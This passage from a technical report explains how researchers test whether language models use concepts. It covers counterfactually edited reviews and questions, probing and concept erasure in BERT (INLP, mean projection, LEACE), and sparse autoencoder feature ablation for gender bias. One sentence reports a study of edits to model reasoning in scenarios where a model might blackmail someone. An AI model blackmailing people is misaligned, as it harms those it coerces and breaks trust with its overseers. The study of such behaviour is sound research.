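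Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, showed that training on edited text can give a model a larger error than training without edits. They first proved this for a linear model with simplified data, where it happened when the edited cues carried less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

They then tested RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "two children are eating" follows from "two children are eating pizza". It no longer follows if an editor changes its "eating" to "drinking" or its "two" to "three". A model trained only on the first kind of edit may learn to check the verb and ignore the number. In one experiment, the training pairs differed only by inserted words. The model scored 79.3% on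 test examples made in the same way but 55.0% on those where the edit involved a negation. Training on the same number of ordinary examples gave 69.3% on the negation edits.

The editors also strengthened a misleading cue. Adding "not" is an easy way to contradict a sentence, so negation words were even more closely associated with contradiction in the edited data than in the ordinary data. When a negation word did not signal a contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

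The evidence for training on rewrites is better for film reviews, which Joshi and He did not test. For inference, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports no generalization benefit from training on edited examples, but still recommends using them to test models. Results are mixed when language models write the edits. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), adding such edits to the training data made inference models less accurate on human-edited English examples but more accurate in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

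Incomplete coverage matters less when researchers use the edits to test a trained model. An edit to the verb still tests whether the output depends on the verb, even if it tests nothing else.

### The average effect of better food

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, a dataset for this kind of measurement. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked people to edit a review's opinion of one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) to be positive, negative or absent, while keeping everything else the same. The dataset has 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people judged each aspect of each text, and five gave the text an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

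The *causal effect of a concept* on a classifier is the average change in its output across such pairs:

effect = (1/n) × Σ [S(edited review) − S(original review)]

Here n is the number of pairs and S is the number of stars that the classifier predicts. The edited review comes first, so a positive effect means more stars. Take three invented pairs in which the food goes from bad to good:

| Original | Edited | Predicted stars | Change |
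|---|---|---|---|
| Cold soup, kind waiter. | Superb soup, kind waiter. | 2 → 5 | +3 |
| Stale bread in a noisy room. | Fresh bread in a noisy room. | 1 → 3 | +2 |
| Dry fish, but a lovely view. | Perfect fish and a lovely view. | 3 → 4 | +1 |

The effect of food is (3 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 2 stars. Comparing all reviews that praise the food with all reviews that criticise it would probably give a larger number. Restaurants with good cooks often have good waiters too, so that comparison would count some of the effect of service as an effect of food. The first pair avoids this because the waiter is equally kind in both versions.

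Abraham and colleagues trained BERT to predict a review's overall rating and measured how much the edits changed its predictions. They also calculated how much the same kinds of edit changed the ratings people gave.

| Change from negative to positive | BERT's prediction | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.90 | +1.84 |
| Service | +1.42 | +0.98 |
| Ambiance | +1.27 | +0.93 |
| Noise | +0.75 | +0.72 |

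All four aspects affect BERT's output, in the same order of importance as for people. Abraham and colleagues describe the two sets of effects as well aligned, but BERT's response to service was almost 50% larger than people's. If good service and good food usually appeared together in the training reviews, BERT may have learned to treat one as evidence of the other, though this can't be confirmed from the averages.

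### Predicting the effect without the edit

Many explanation methods try to estimate a concept's effect without an edited version of the text, since researchers usually don't have one. CEBaB lets researchers check these estimates against measured effects. For each pair of reviews, a method predicts how the probabilities of the five star ratings will change. The pattern error in the table is 0 if the predicted changes are in the right proportions and about 1 if they are unrelated to the measured changes. The size error compares only the overall amount of predicted and measured change. Both errors are for BERT, and lower is better.

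| Method | Pattern error | Size error |
|---|---|---|
| Random prediction | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Matched review | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 |

A simple baseline finds a different real review with the aspects that the edited one would have, and compares the classifier's output on that review with its output on the original. S-Learner fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspects. INLP repeats amnesic probing several times. TCAV measures how the output responds to a small step along the concept's direction.

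None of the more elaborate methods clearly beat the baseline. INLP predicted the pattern about as well but was worse than random at predicting the size, which is a reason to be wary of using ablations to measure how strongly a model depends on a concept. TCAV did badly, but it was at a disadvantage because, unlike the baseline and S-Learner, it had no information about whether the edit would make the aspect better or worse.

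In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, a language model, instead of human editors. For each text, they started with a list of facts and rules for how some facts influence others. GPT-4o then wrote a job applicant's statement, a medical forum post or an interview with a nurse. To make a pair, they changed one fact, updated the facts that depended on it, and had GPT-4o rewrite the text with the same outline and author's background.

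The best method, an improved form of the matched review, put the effects of two changes in the right order 74% of the time, compared with about half for random guessing. A linear method for erasing concepts from activations, which Toker and colleagues tested only on the medical posts, scored 46%. Asking a language model to write the edited text scored 49%, although *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) had found this approach very effective on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suspect it did well there because language models are good at imitating human edits to short, simple texts.

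The two datasets also define a change differently. In the rules for job applicants, gender affects education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender can also change the degree in the statement. A screening model that ignored gender but relied on degrees would then show an effect of gender. That effect is a reasonable measure of how the model's output would have differed had the applicant been of a different gender, but it does not show that the model *uses* gender in this report's sense, which requires gender to have an effect when everything else is held fixed.

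### When an edit changes more than one thing

Even a careful editor has difficulty holding the rest fixed. In the third invented pair, "but" had to become "and" once the fish was good, and a classifier that treats "but" as a sign of complaint would also react to that change. Some real edits in CEBaB are worse. One pair is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The second version was supposed to give no opinion on the ambiance, and most of the people who checked it agreed that it gave none. But it reversed the whole verdict, and the rating people gave went from one star to five.

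Language models have similar trouble. *iFlip* (2026) describes a trade-off between changing the label and keeping the edit small. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), researchers asked models to revise a problem so that their answer would change to a given target. In one example, the target was 25, but the model answered its revised problem with 26. *RATE* (2024) suggests checking a rewritten text by rewriting it again to change the concept back. If the first rewrite changed only the concept, the second should restore the original score, and any remaining difference comes from the rewriting.

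An edit can also have too little effect because it reads unnaturally. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested edits to the reasoning that language models write out before they act, in scenarios where the model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten edits barely affected how often it did so. Replacement sentences that the model generated at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. The handwritten sentences often clashed with the surrounding text, and the reasoning that followed either didn't reflect them or quickly returned to the earlier plan.

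The opposite mistake is to attribute to a concept changes that any rewording would have caused. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It changed 14.1% of its answers when they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question, so the 14.9% is weak evidence that the model uses gender.

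They recommend comparing every edit with a paraphrase that changes the same share of the text, because larger paraphrases change more answers. When they applied this comparison to an earlier study of medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect beyond that of paraphrasing, and none of the 5 involved gender. The method can detect a strong dependence. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of one model's answers. A negative result is weaker evidence, because a paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly and so make a real effect harder to detect.

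Counting changed answers can also miss a small but consistent effect. When Yang and colleagues changed biographies of professors and nurses from male to female, the model Qwen3-32B shifted slightly towards "nurse" on average but rarely changed its answer. Averaging preserves a consistent effect while largely cancelling random disturbances, which push the output in both directions. CEBaB's average effects are therefore less sensitive to these disturbances than a count of changed answers would be, and paraphrasing is unlikely to explain a consistent rise of nearly two stars. But averaging does not remove a side effect that accompanies every edit, such as making the text shorter.

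### What an edit to the input leaves open

We can't use CEBaB to test whether a classifier responds to prices or to the type of cuisine, because nobody edited the reviews to change those. Researchers who draw up any list of concepts in advance can likewise test only the concepts on it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used a language model to propose the concepts and then tested each one with edited inputs. Across seven models and three decision tasks, this method recovered known influences, such as gender and race in hiring, and found others that earlier manual work had not covered, including Spanish fluency and formal writing. A longer list helps, but it can still omit a concept that affects a model's decisions.

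Input edits also do not show where in the model the dependence lies, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) illustrates with CEBaB. Calculating the effect of food on the rating leaves out every variable between the two, including all of the network's activations. Two classifiers could therefore show the same two-star effect but compute it in entirely different ways.

To find where a model uses a concept, researchers can combine edited inputs with activation patching. For example, they can copy activations from the "superb soup" review into the model's run on the "cold soup" review, one layer at a time, and see where the predicted rating rises. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on this combination, in which entrants had to find the language model components that handle a given variable.

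*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) instead trains a separate module to edit a language model's activations until the model behaves as it would on the counterfactual input. The researchers then remove one internal edit at a time and measure how much the behaviour changes. This can show which edits matter for reproducing the behaviour but, as with steering, the edits may work through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

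## Grammar in BERT: information that can be read out and removed without harm

Researchers can't edit the parts of speech out of a sentence the way they can reverse the opinion in a film review. To find out whether a language model uses grammar, they have therefore mostly worked inside the network, first reading out grammatical properties with probes and then deleting what the probes found.

### Encoders that had no use for tense

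Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data that made a grammatical property useless and checked whether probes could still read it. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. From a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so it cannot help a network do the task. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on equally many pairs from the whole collection. They then trained probes to tell past from present in new sentences, and did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

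| Property | Probe accuracy, ordinary training data | Probe accuracy, property held constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. The figures are for one of four sentence encoders, all simpler than BERT. Across the other three, the largest drop was 2.6 points. The tense labels were imperfect, matching an existing set only 89% of the time, but a few stray present-tense sentences can hardly explain results this close.

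Much of the information about tense came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. The encoders started with embeddings that a separate training procedure had learned from a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random numbers instead and trained on the full collection, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. This was still better than guessing, and holding tense constant again made little difference. The probe's accuracy was 63.1% with tense held constant and 63.8% for the comparison network.

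They also built an artificial task to test whether a network would encode pure noise. Each example was a pair of strings made of the letters a and b, and the second string counted as following from the first if both began with the same letter. They then inserted a c at a random position in half of the strings. The network solved the task perfectly, and a probe could tell whether a string contained a c with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for guessing. Smaller networks retained less information about the c. Apparently, a network that has to carry the first letter to the end of a string also carries a lot of other information if it has the capacity.

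The network answered correctly with and without the c, so the c can't have determined its answers. The evidence about tense is less direct. Ravichander and colleagues made tense useless for the training task, but they did not change the tense of a sentence and check whether the answer changed.

### Deleting a property one direction at a time

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted grammatical properties from BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. Deleting one direction is usually not enough, because several directions may each carry part of the property. They therefore used *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), a method from *Null It Out* (2020) that repeats the deletion:

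1. Train a linear probe, with weights wₖ, to read the property from the current activations hₖ.
2. Remove whatever lies along those weights, with the same formula as for the phone detector, to get hₖ₊₁.
3. Repeat until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Let BERT finish its computation from the final activations, hₙ, and compare the share of words it gets right, A: effect = A(h₀) − A(hₙ)

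If the property has more than two labels, the probe has a set of weights for each, and every round removes one direction per label.

Take four verb forms with two activations each. The numbers are invented.

| Word | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| walked | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| ran | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |
| walks | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| runs | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) | (0, 0) |

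The first number is 1 for past forms and −1 for present forms, so a probe with w = (1, 0) classifies tense perfectly. Round 1 sets that number to zero. A second probe can still classify three of the four words correctly by calling a word past if its remaining number is above 2. Round 2 therefore removes w = (0, 1) as well, which erases the difference between walking and running along with the tense. A model whose task depended only on which verb it was given would now fail, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had been using tense.

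### What BERT could do without

Elazar and colleagues removed six properties from BERT's last layer: whether a word starts a phrase, whether it ends one, named entities (such as people and places), coarse parts of speech (12 labels), fine parts of speech (45 labels), and dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical role, such as subject. BERT could see the word it had to produce, so its accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

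| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase start | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase end | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
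| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could identify phrase boundaries well above chance, yet removing that information slightly raised word accuracy. Coarse parts of speech were only somewhat easier to identify, but removing them lowered word accuracy by 32 points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property would lower word accuracy, although six is a small sample for estimating a correlation.

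The phrase-boundary result covers only the last step, in which BERT turns its final activations into a word. Elazar and colleagues suspected that earlier layers had already used the boundaries. They repeated the experiment with each word hidden, so that BERT had to infer it from the context, as in its original training. Before any removal, BERT predicted 57.7% of the words correctly. Removing phrase starts from the last layer lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Removing either from the middle layers lowered accuracy the most, although the loss from removing phrase starts was small even there. So BERT probably uses phrase boundaries a little in its middle layers.

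The kinds of mistakes BERT made are good evidence that it uses parts of speech. With the coarse labels removed and the words hidden, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate", "of" with "say" and "a" with "final". Its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. Elazar and colleagues also counted how often BERT put a noun or verb where the text had a determiner (such as "the"), a conjunction or a punctuation mark. The count rose from 200 to 3,982 out of 12,700 such places. Indiscriminate damage would be unlikely to produce so many mistakes of this type.

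### Two controls

The first control, a common one, was to remove the same number of directions chosen at random. For coarse parts of speech, this caused a drop of less than 5 points, so most of the 32-point drop depended on which directions the researchers removed.

Removing dependency labels meant removing 738 of 768 directions. As a control, removing 738 random directions lowered word accuracy to 12.3%. Removing the label directions lowered it to 7.1%, which is weak evidence that BERT uses dependency labels, since the control did nearly as much damage. When the words were hidden, removing the labels meant removing all 768 directions, so accuracy fell to 4.7% in both the test and the control.

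In the second control, Elazar and colleagues restored the deleted labels by attaching 32 extra numbers to each word's activations to represent its true label, and retrained BERT's final step to use them. If the removal had deleted only the labels, accuracy should recover. Supplying labels and retraining improved an undamaged BERT by 3 to 4 points, so full recovery means about 97% or 98%. Accuracy reached 97.3% for coarse parts of speech but only 73.8% for dependency labels, so removing dependency labels must have destroyed other information too.

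Even full recovery does not prove that the procedure removed only the intended information. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained step may use the label to make up for something else that was lost.

### Damage to correlated properties

Deletion can remove too much or too little, and Barez and colleagues still list both risks in their survey. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, examined the first risk by running INLP on classifiers that did not use the concept being deleted. In one experiment, the classifier's task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". They trained the classifier on examples that either all contained negation words or all lacked them, so that it would not learn to rely on the concept and deleting it should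 have made no difference.

Repeated deletion eventually reduced the classifier to guessing, but only when negation words were correlated with contradiction in the data used to train the probes. Under amnesic probing, that drop in accuracy would count as evidence that the classifier had been using negation words. Elazar and colleagues would have compared it with the drop from deleting random directions, but that comparison could easily have failed to reveal the mistake, as with the phone detector.

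In the four-verb example, changing "walks" to "walked" adds (2, 2) to the activations, as does changing "runs" to "ran", so tense lies along (1, 1). The probe's direction is (1, 0) because the kind of probe used in INLP is trained to find the widest gap between the past and present forms. Removing (1, 0) leaves part of the tense mixed with the identity of the verb, and the next round removes both.

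Kumar and colleagues proved that this problem can arise even under conditions that favour the probe. In their proof, one set of activations carries only the concept and is enough to read it perfectly, while a separate set carries only what the main task needs. A probe trained to find the widest gap between the classes will still give weight to the task's activations if they help separate the examples that are hardest to tell apart.

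### Removing less

*Mean projection*, which *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares with INLP, does not need a trained probe. For two labels, it takes the difference d between the average activations of the two groups and removes only that direction:

h′ = h − (h·d / d·d) d

In the example, the past forms average (1, 1) and the present forms average (−1, −1), so the tense direction is d = (2, 2). With more than two labels, researchers remove one such direction per label, and do so only once.

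*LEACE* (2023) proves that such a deletion is complete if and only if the average activations are the same for every label. A deletion is complete when no linear probe can achieve a lower average error than one that ignores the activations, on the error measures that researchers normally use to train probes. Mean projection makes these averages equal, and so do many other changes to the activations. The LEACE method, short for *least-squares concept erasure*, picks the one that alters the activations least, by average squared distance.

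It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, then removes the directions that are correlated with the label, and finally undoes the rescaling. For two labels, this comes to

h′ = h − [d·Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / d·Σ⁻¹d] d

where μ is the average activation and Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. Like mean projection, LEACE moves each word along d, but it takes account of the variation that has nothing to do with the label when it works out how far.

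| Word | Original | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walked | (1, 3) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| walks | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| ran | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, −2) |
| runs | (−1, −3) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (0, −2) |
| Average squared change | | 6 | 4 | 2 |

All three methods make the past and present forms of each verb identical. Mean projection and LEACE also keep the two verbs distinct, and LEACE does so with half as much change as mean projection.

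In BERT, where a property seems to matter also depends on the method used to remove it. In the *LEACE* paper's test with 18 parts of speech, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 directions, and a probe could still do better than guessing. LEACE removed 17 directions. INLP hurt word prediction most at layer 6, while LEACE did only mild damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11.

### Repeating the tests

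In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the six BERT experiments with all three methods. The table gives word accuracy after each deletion, with the random control in brackets. BERT's accuracy before deletion was again 94.1%.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |
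| Fine part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Dependency label | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |

With INLP, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so these results give no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. One of them is fine-grained part of speech, for which Elazar and colleagues had found an effect much larger than the control's. INLP had to remove 765 directions for this property, compared with 585 in the earlier study. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to chance factors such as the probes' starting weights.

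The other methods removed only 12, 45 and 41 directions. Deleting that many random directions hardly affected BERT, but deleting the targeted ones clearly did. This is much better evidence that BERT uses dependency labels than the original experiment. Giving the labels back also restored accuracy to about 97% with either method, compared with 87% after INLP.

The effects also became smaller. Removing coarse parts of speech caused a drop of 32 points in the original experiment and 21 in the repetition with INLP, but only 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. The last two methods delete less, but they were just as thorough by the usual test, since new probes for coarse part of speech did worse than always guessing the most common label. Most of the drop under INLP therefore probably came from damage to other information. BERT does use parts of speech in its last step, but apparently much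 less than it first appeared.

The numbers come from a single run, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say other runs gave similar results. They could not repeat the phrase-boundary experiments because the data were unavailable.

Part of speech also matters in larger language models, and the measured effect of deleting it again depends on the method. The *LEACE* paper describes deleting it from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a 2023 model. This raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random deletions left it at 0.69. Another method that meets the equal-averages condition but preserves less of everything else raised the error to 3.24. Researchers using only that method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

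### Information that survives

All these methods delete only what a linear probe can read. Suppose that plural nouns have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and singular nouns have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so mean projection and LEACE change nothing. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every plural and −1 for every singular, and a later layer could compute something like that product. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that when two groups have equal averages, even a linear score may rank members of one above members of the other more often than chance.

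BERT's later layers can make a deleted property readable again. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on the later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers may have used non-linear traces, or information from the special markers that BERT adds to its input, which the deletion had left alone. The *LEACE* paper conjectures that no general method can remove every non-linear trace without doing other damage.

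A property can look unused when some information about it survives removal. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested INLP on a task where they knew which properties determine the answer. Each pair of sentences differed in one noun phrase. For example, "I ate an apple" implies "I ate fruit", but negation reverses the implication, so "I didn't eat fruit" implies "I didn't eat an apple". The right answer depends only on how the two phrases are related and whether the context reverses the direction of implication.

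They deleted both properties together from a version of RoBERTa that scored 79.8% on the task, and its accuracy did not fall. They then deleted the right answer itself. A probe's accuracy at reading the answer dropped from 78% to 41%, but the model's own accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. The answer must still have been in the activations in a form that the probes missed. Deleting the answer from a similar model lowered its accuracy by 16.5 points, so INLP does not always fail this way.

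Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removes too little when a property has only a few labels. Phrase starts and phrase ends have two labels each, and INLP removed only 36 directions for starts and 22 for ends. BERT's unchanged accuracy could therefore mean that it did not use phrase boundaries in its last step, or that INLP left enough information about them for BERT to use.

### Testing a property that the task requires

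Such results are easier to interpret when the model cannot do the task without the property. Lasri and colleagues had BERT choose between verb forms such as "goes" and "go", which requires knowing whether the subject is singular or plural. Deleting grammatical number at the subject's position made BERT worse at this in the first eight layers, while deleting it at the verb's position did so only in the last few. The information evidently moves from the subject to the verb in the layers between, and most of it passes through other words in the sentence.

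The deleted directions had to match the kind of word, because BERT encodes number along different directions for nouns and verbs. When Lasri and colleagues deleted the verb directions from the subject, BERT's choices did not get worse, although they plainly depended on the subject's number. A harmless deletion can therefore mean that the researcher removed the wrong encoding of the information.

Researchers can also switch a property to its opposite instead of deleting it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches on the same choice of verb form in BERT. They used separate probes to measure how thoroughly each intervention changed the subject's number and how well it preserved a nearby noun's number. More thorough methods tended to disturb the nearby noun's number more, and no method was reliable in every layer. But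 switching singular to plural was far more reliable than deleting number. One likely reason is that BERT often processes plural subjects but never processes a subject with no number.

In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) applied such a switch to a newer model, Llama 3 8B, without training a probe to find the direction. They moved the activations in whichever direction raised the score of "are" relative to "is". A change chosen this way is almost bound to affect the verb, so its success, like that of steering, is little evidence of how the model normally determines the verb's form.

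## Gender in a classifier of professions

Researchers needed labels for a property to delete it from BERT, and pictures of birds on the wrong background to retrain the last layer of the Waterbirds network. Neither approach works for a researcher who doesn't know what cue a model has picked up and has no data in which the cue doesn't match the concept. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tried to do without such labels or data. They broke a model's activations into parts small enough for a person to understand, then had a person decide which parts the model should not use.

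They tested this on Bias in Bios, a collection of biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could tell the professions apart by gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. They ran each biography through Pythia-70M, a small language model, averaged the activations at one layer over all the words, and trained a linear classifier on the averages.

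On the balanced set, the classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time. Reading "nurse" as "woman" and "professor" as "man", the same answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, where a classifier that ignored gender would score 50%. Because the four groups are the same size, these two figures are enough to work out the accuracy on people who fit the training pattern (*matched*) and on those who don't (*mismatched*):

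profession score = (matched + mismatched) / 2

gender score = (matched + 1 − mismatched) / 2

The classifier was right about 99.3% of the female nurses and male professors but only 24.5% of the male nurses and female professors, which is much worse than guessing. It clearly used gender more than anything else.

### Splitting activations into features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate small network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

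x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a direction, each f is a number (zero or more) for how strongly that direction is present, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the sum fails to capture. The autoencoder learns its directions from ordinary text, without labels, by minimising

‖ε‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes every active direction, so the autoencoder uses only a few at a time. A direction found this way, together with its f, is a *sparse autoencoder feature*. Each autoencoder for Pythia had 64 times as many features as its layer had activations, but after most layers only about 50 to 110 were active on a typical word. The sum missed between 1% and 17% of the variation in the activations, depending on the layer. Marks and colleagues kept the missing part ε in the computation, so that rewriting the activations did not change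 the model's output.

An invented example shows why this helps with deletion. Suppose a layer has two activations, a "nursing" feature with direction (1, 0) and a "female" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8). A word that activates both at strength 2 has the activations

2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 1.6)

Setting the "female" feature to zero leaves (2, 0), the full nursing part. Linearly erasing the direction (0.6, 0.8) would leave (1.28, −0.96), removing some of the nursing part too, because the two directions overlap. The advantage of zeroing the feature depends on the autoencoder having found the right directions, which its training does not guarantee.

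The features seem easier to understand than neurons. Marks and colleagues asked volunteers, mostly machine learning researchers, to rate how interpretable features and neurons were from 0 to 100. The features that mattered most to the profession classifier averaged 81.5, and the neurons that mattered most averaged 36.0.

### Estimating what each feature does

To measure a feature's effect on the classifier, a researcher can set the feature to zero and see how much the loss rises. The loss m is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer, so it rises as the right answer becomes less likely. Doing this for every feature in every layer would require a separate run of the model for each. A much cheaper estimate multiplies the slope of the loss by the size of the change:

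effect of f ≈ (∂m/∂f) × (0 − f)

One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, gives the slopes for all the features. But the estimate can be badly wrong when the loss doesn't change linearly with a feature. Suppose a biography's only clue is a "female" feature with f = 4, and the classifier gives "nurse" a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ), or 98%. Removing the feature lowers this to 50% and raises the loss by 0.68. But the loss is almost flat at f = 4, because the probability is already close to 100%, so the estimated increase is only 0.07.

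Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the slope over ten points between zero and the feature's actual value. In the example, this gives 0.77, which is close enough to decide which features to examine. In their own tests, the single-slope estimate was generally good but too small in the earliest layers, where averaging improved it a lot.

### Letting a person judge

The method built on these estimates is *SHIFT*, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming:

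1. Estimate every feature's effect on the classifier, using the training data, and keep the features with large effects.
2. Have a person inspect each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features by setting them to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same training data with the ablations in place.

The first step finds large effects for both "she" features and "nurse" features, and only the second step separates them. In that step, the researchers looked at the texts that activated each feature most and the words it made the model more likely to produce. They removed a feature that responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted "husband" and "née". They kept another that responded to "RN" (registered nurse) and "nurse".

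For Pythia, 67 features passed the first step, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. Many of these detected gendered pronouns or names. The researchers repeated the procedure with Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, and removed 43 of 46 features. The last row of the table is for a classifier trained on balanced data, which SHIFT does not use.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: worst group |
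|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

After retraining, both classifiers did almost as well as if they had been trained on balanced data. Ablating the same number of random features changed nothing, but this is a weak control because most random features are probably inactive on any given biography.

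Gender still predicted the label perfectly in the training data, so the retrained classifier would presumably have learned to rely on it again if the ablations had left it readable. Its gender score of 52.0% suggests that the ablations left little gender information that a linear classifier could easily use.

Neurons worked less well than features. People could interpret hardly any of them, so the researchers instead used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons that contributed most to the gender score. Even with this unfair advantage, worst-group accuracy for Pythia was only 41.5%, because the neurons that mattered for gender also mattered for profession. Picking 55 features in the same way gave 62.9%, still below the 76.0% achieved when people judged the features.

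A simpler method did better than the neurons. It described each biography only by how similar its activations were to those of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". Its worst-group accuracy was 67.7% for Pythia and 86.7% for Gemma. On Gemma, it beat SHIFT before SHIFT's retraining step but not after it.

Better autoencoders may reduce the need to retrain. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes the same test with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts. Ablation alone gave 90.2% accuracy for profession and 88.5% for the worst group, and retraining added little.

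### A test that was too easy

Other researchers later repeated the Pythia experiment and found that most of the gain came from the simplest features. Ten of the 55 ablated features were at the embedding layer, where a word's activations depend only on the word itself. Ablating a "she" feature there is nearly the same as deleting "she" from the text. The researchers also deleted pronouns and gendered titles directly from the biased training data before training a classifier.

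| Method (Pythia) | Profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Ablating all 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Ablating only the 10 at the embedding layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Ablating only the other 45 | 84.0% | 58.5% |
| Deleting gendered words, classifier on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

The ten embedding features account for about nine tenths of the gain on both measures. Deleting words did as well as SHIFT with retraining, and it doesn't require an autoencoder or someone to read through features. But its results depended on the layer. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, deleting words gave only 86.5% for profession, and someone without balanced data would have no obvious way to know that layer 1 was better.

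The task hardly requires a language model. Working with a different model, the critics deleted the gendered words and trained a classifier on only the averaged word embeddings, and it scored 92.7%.

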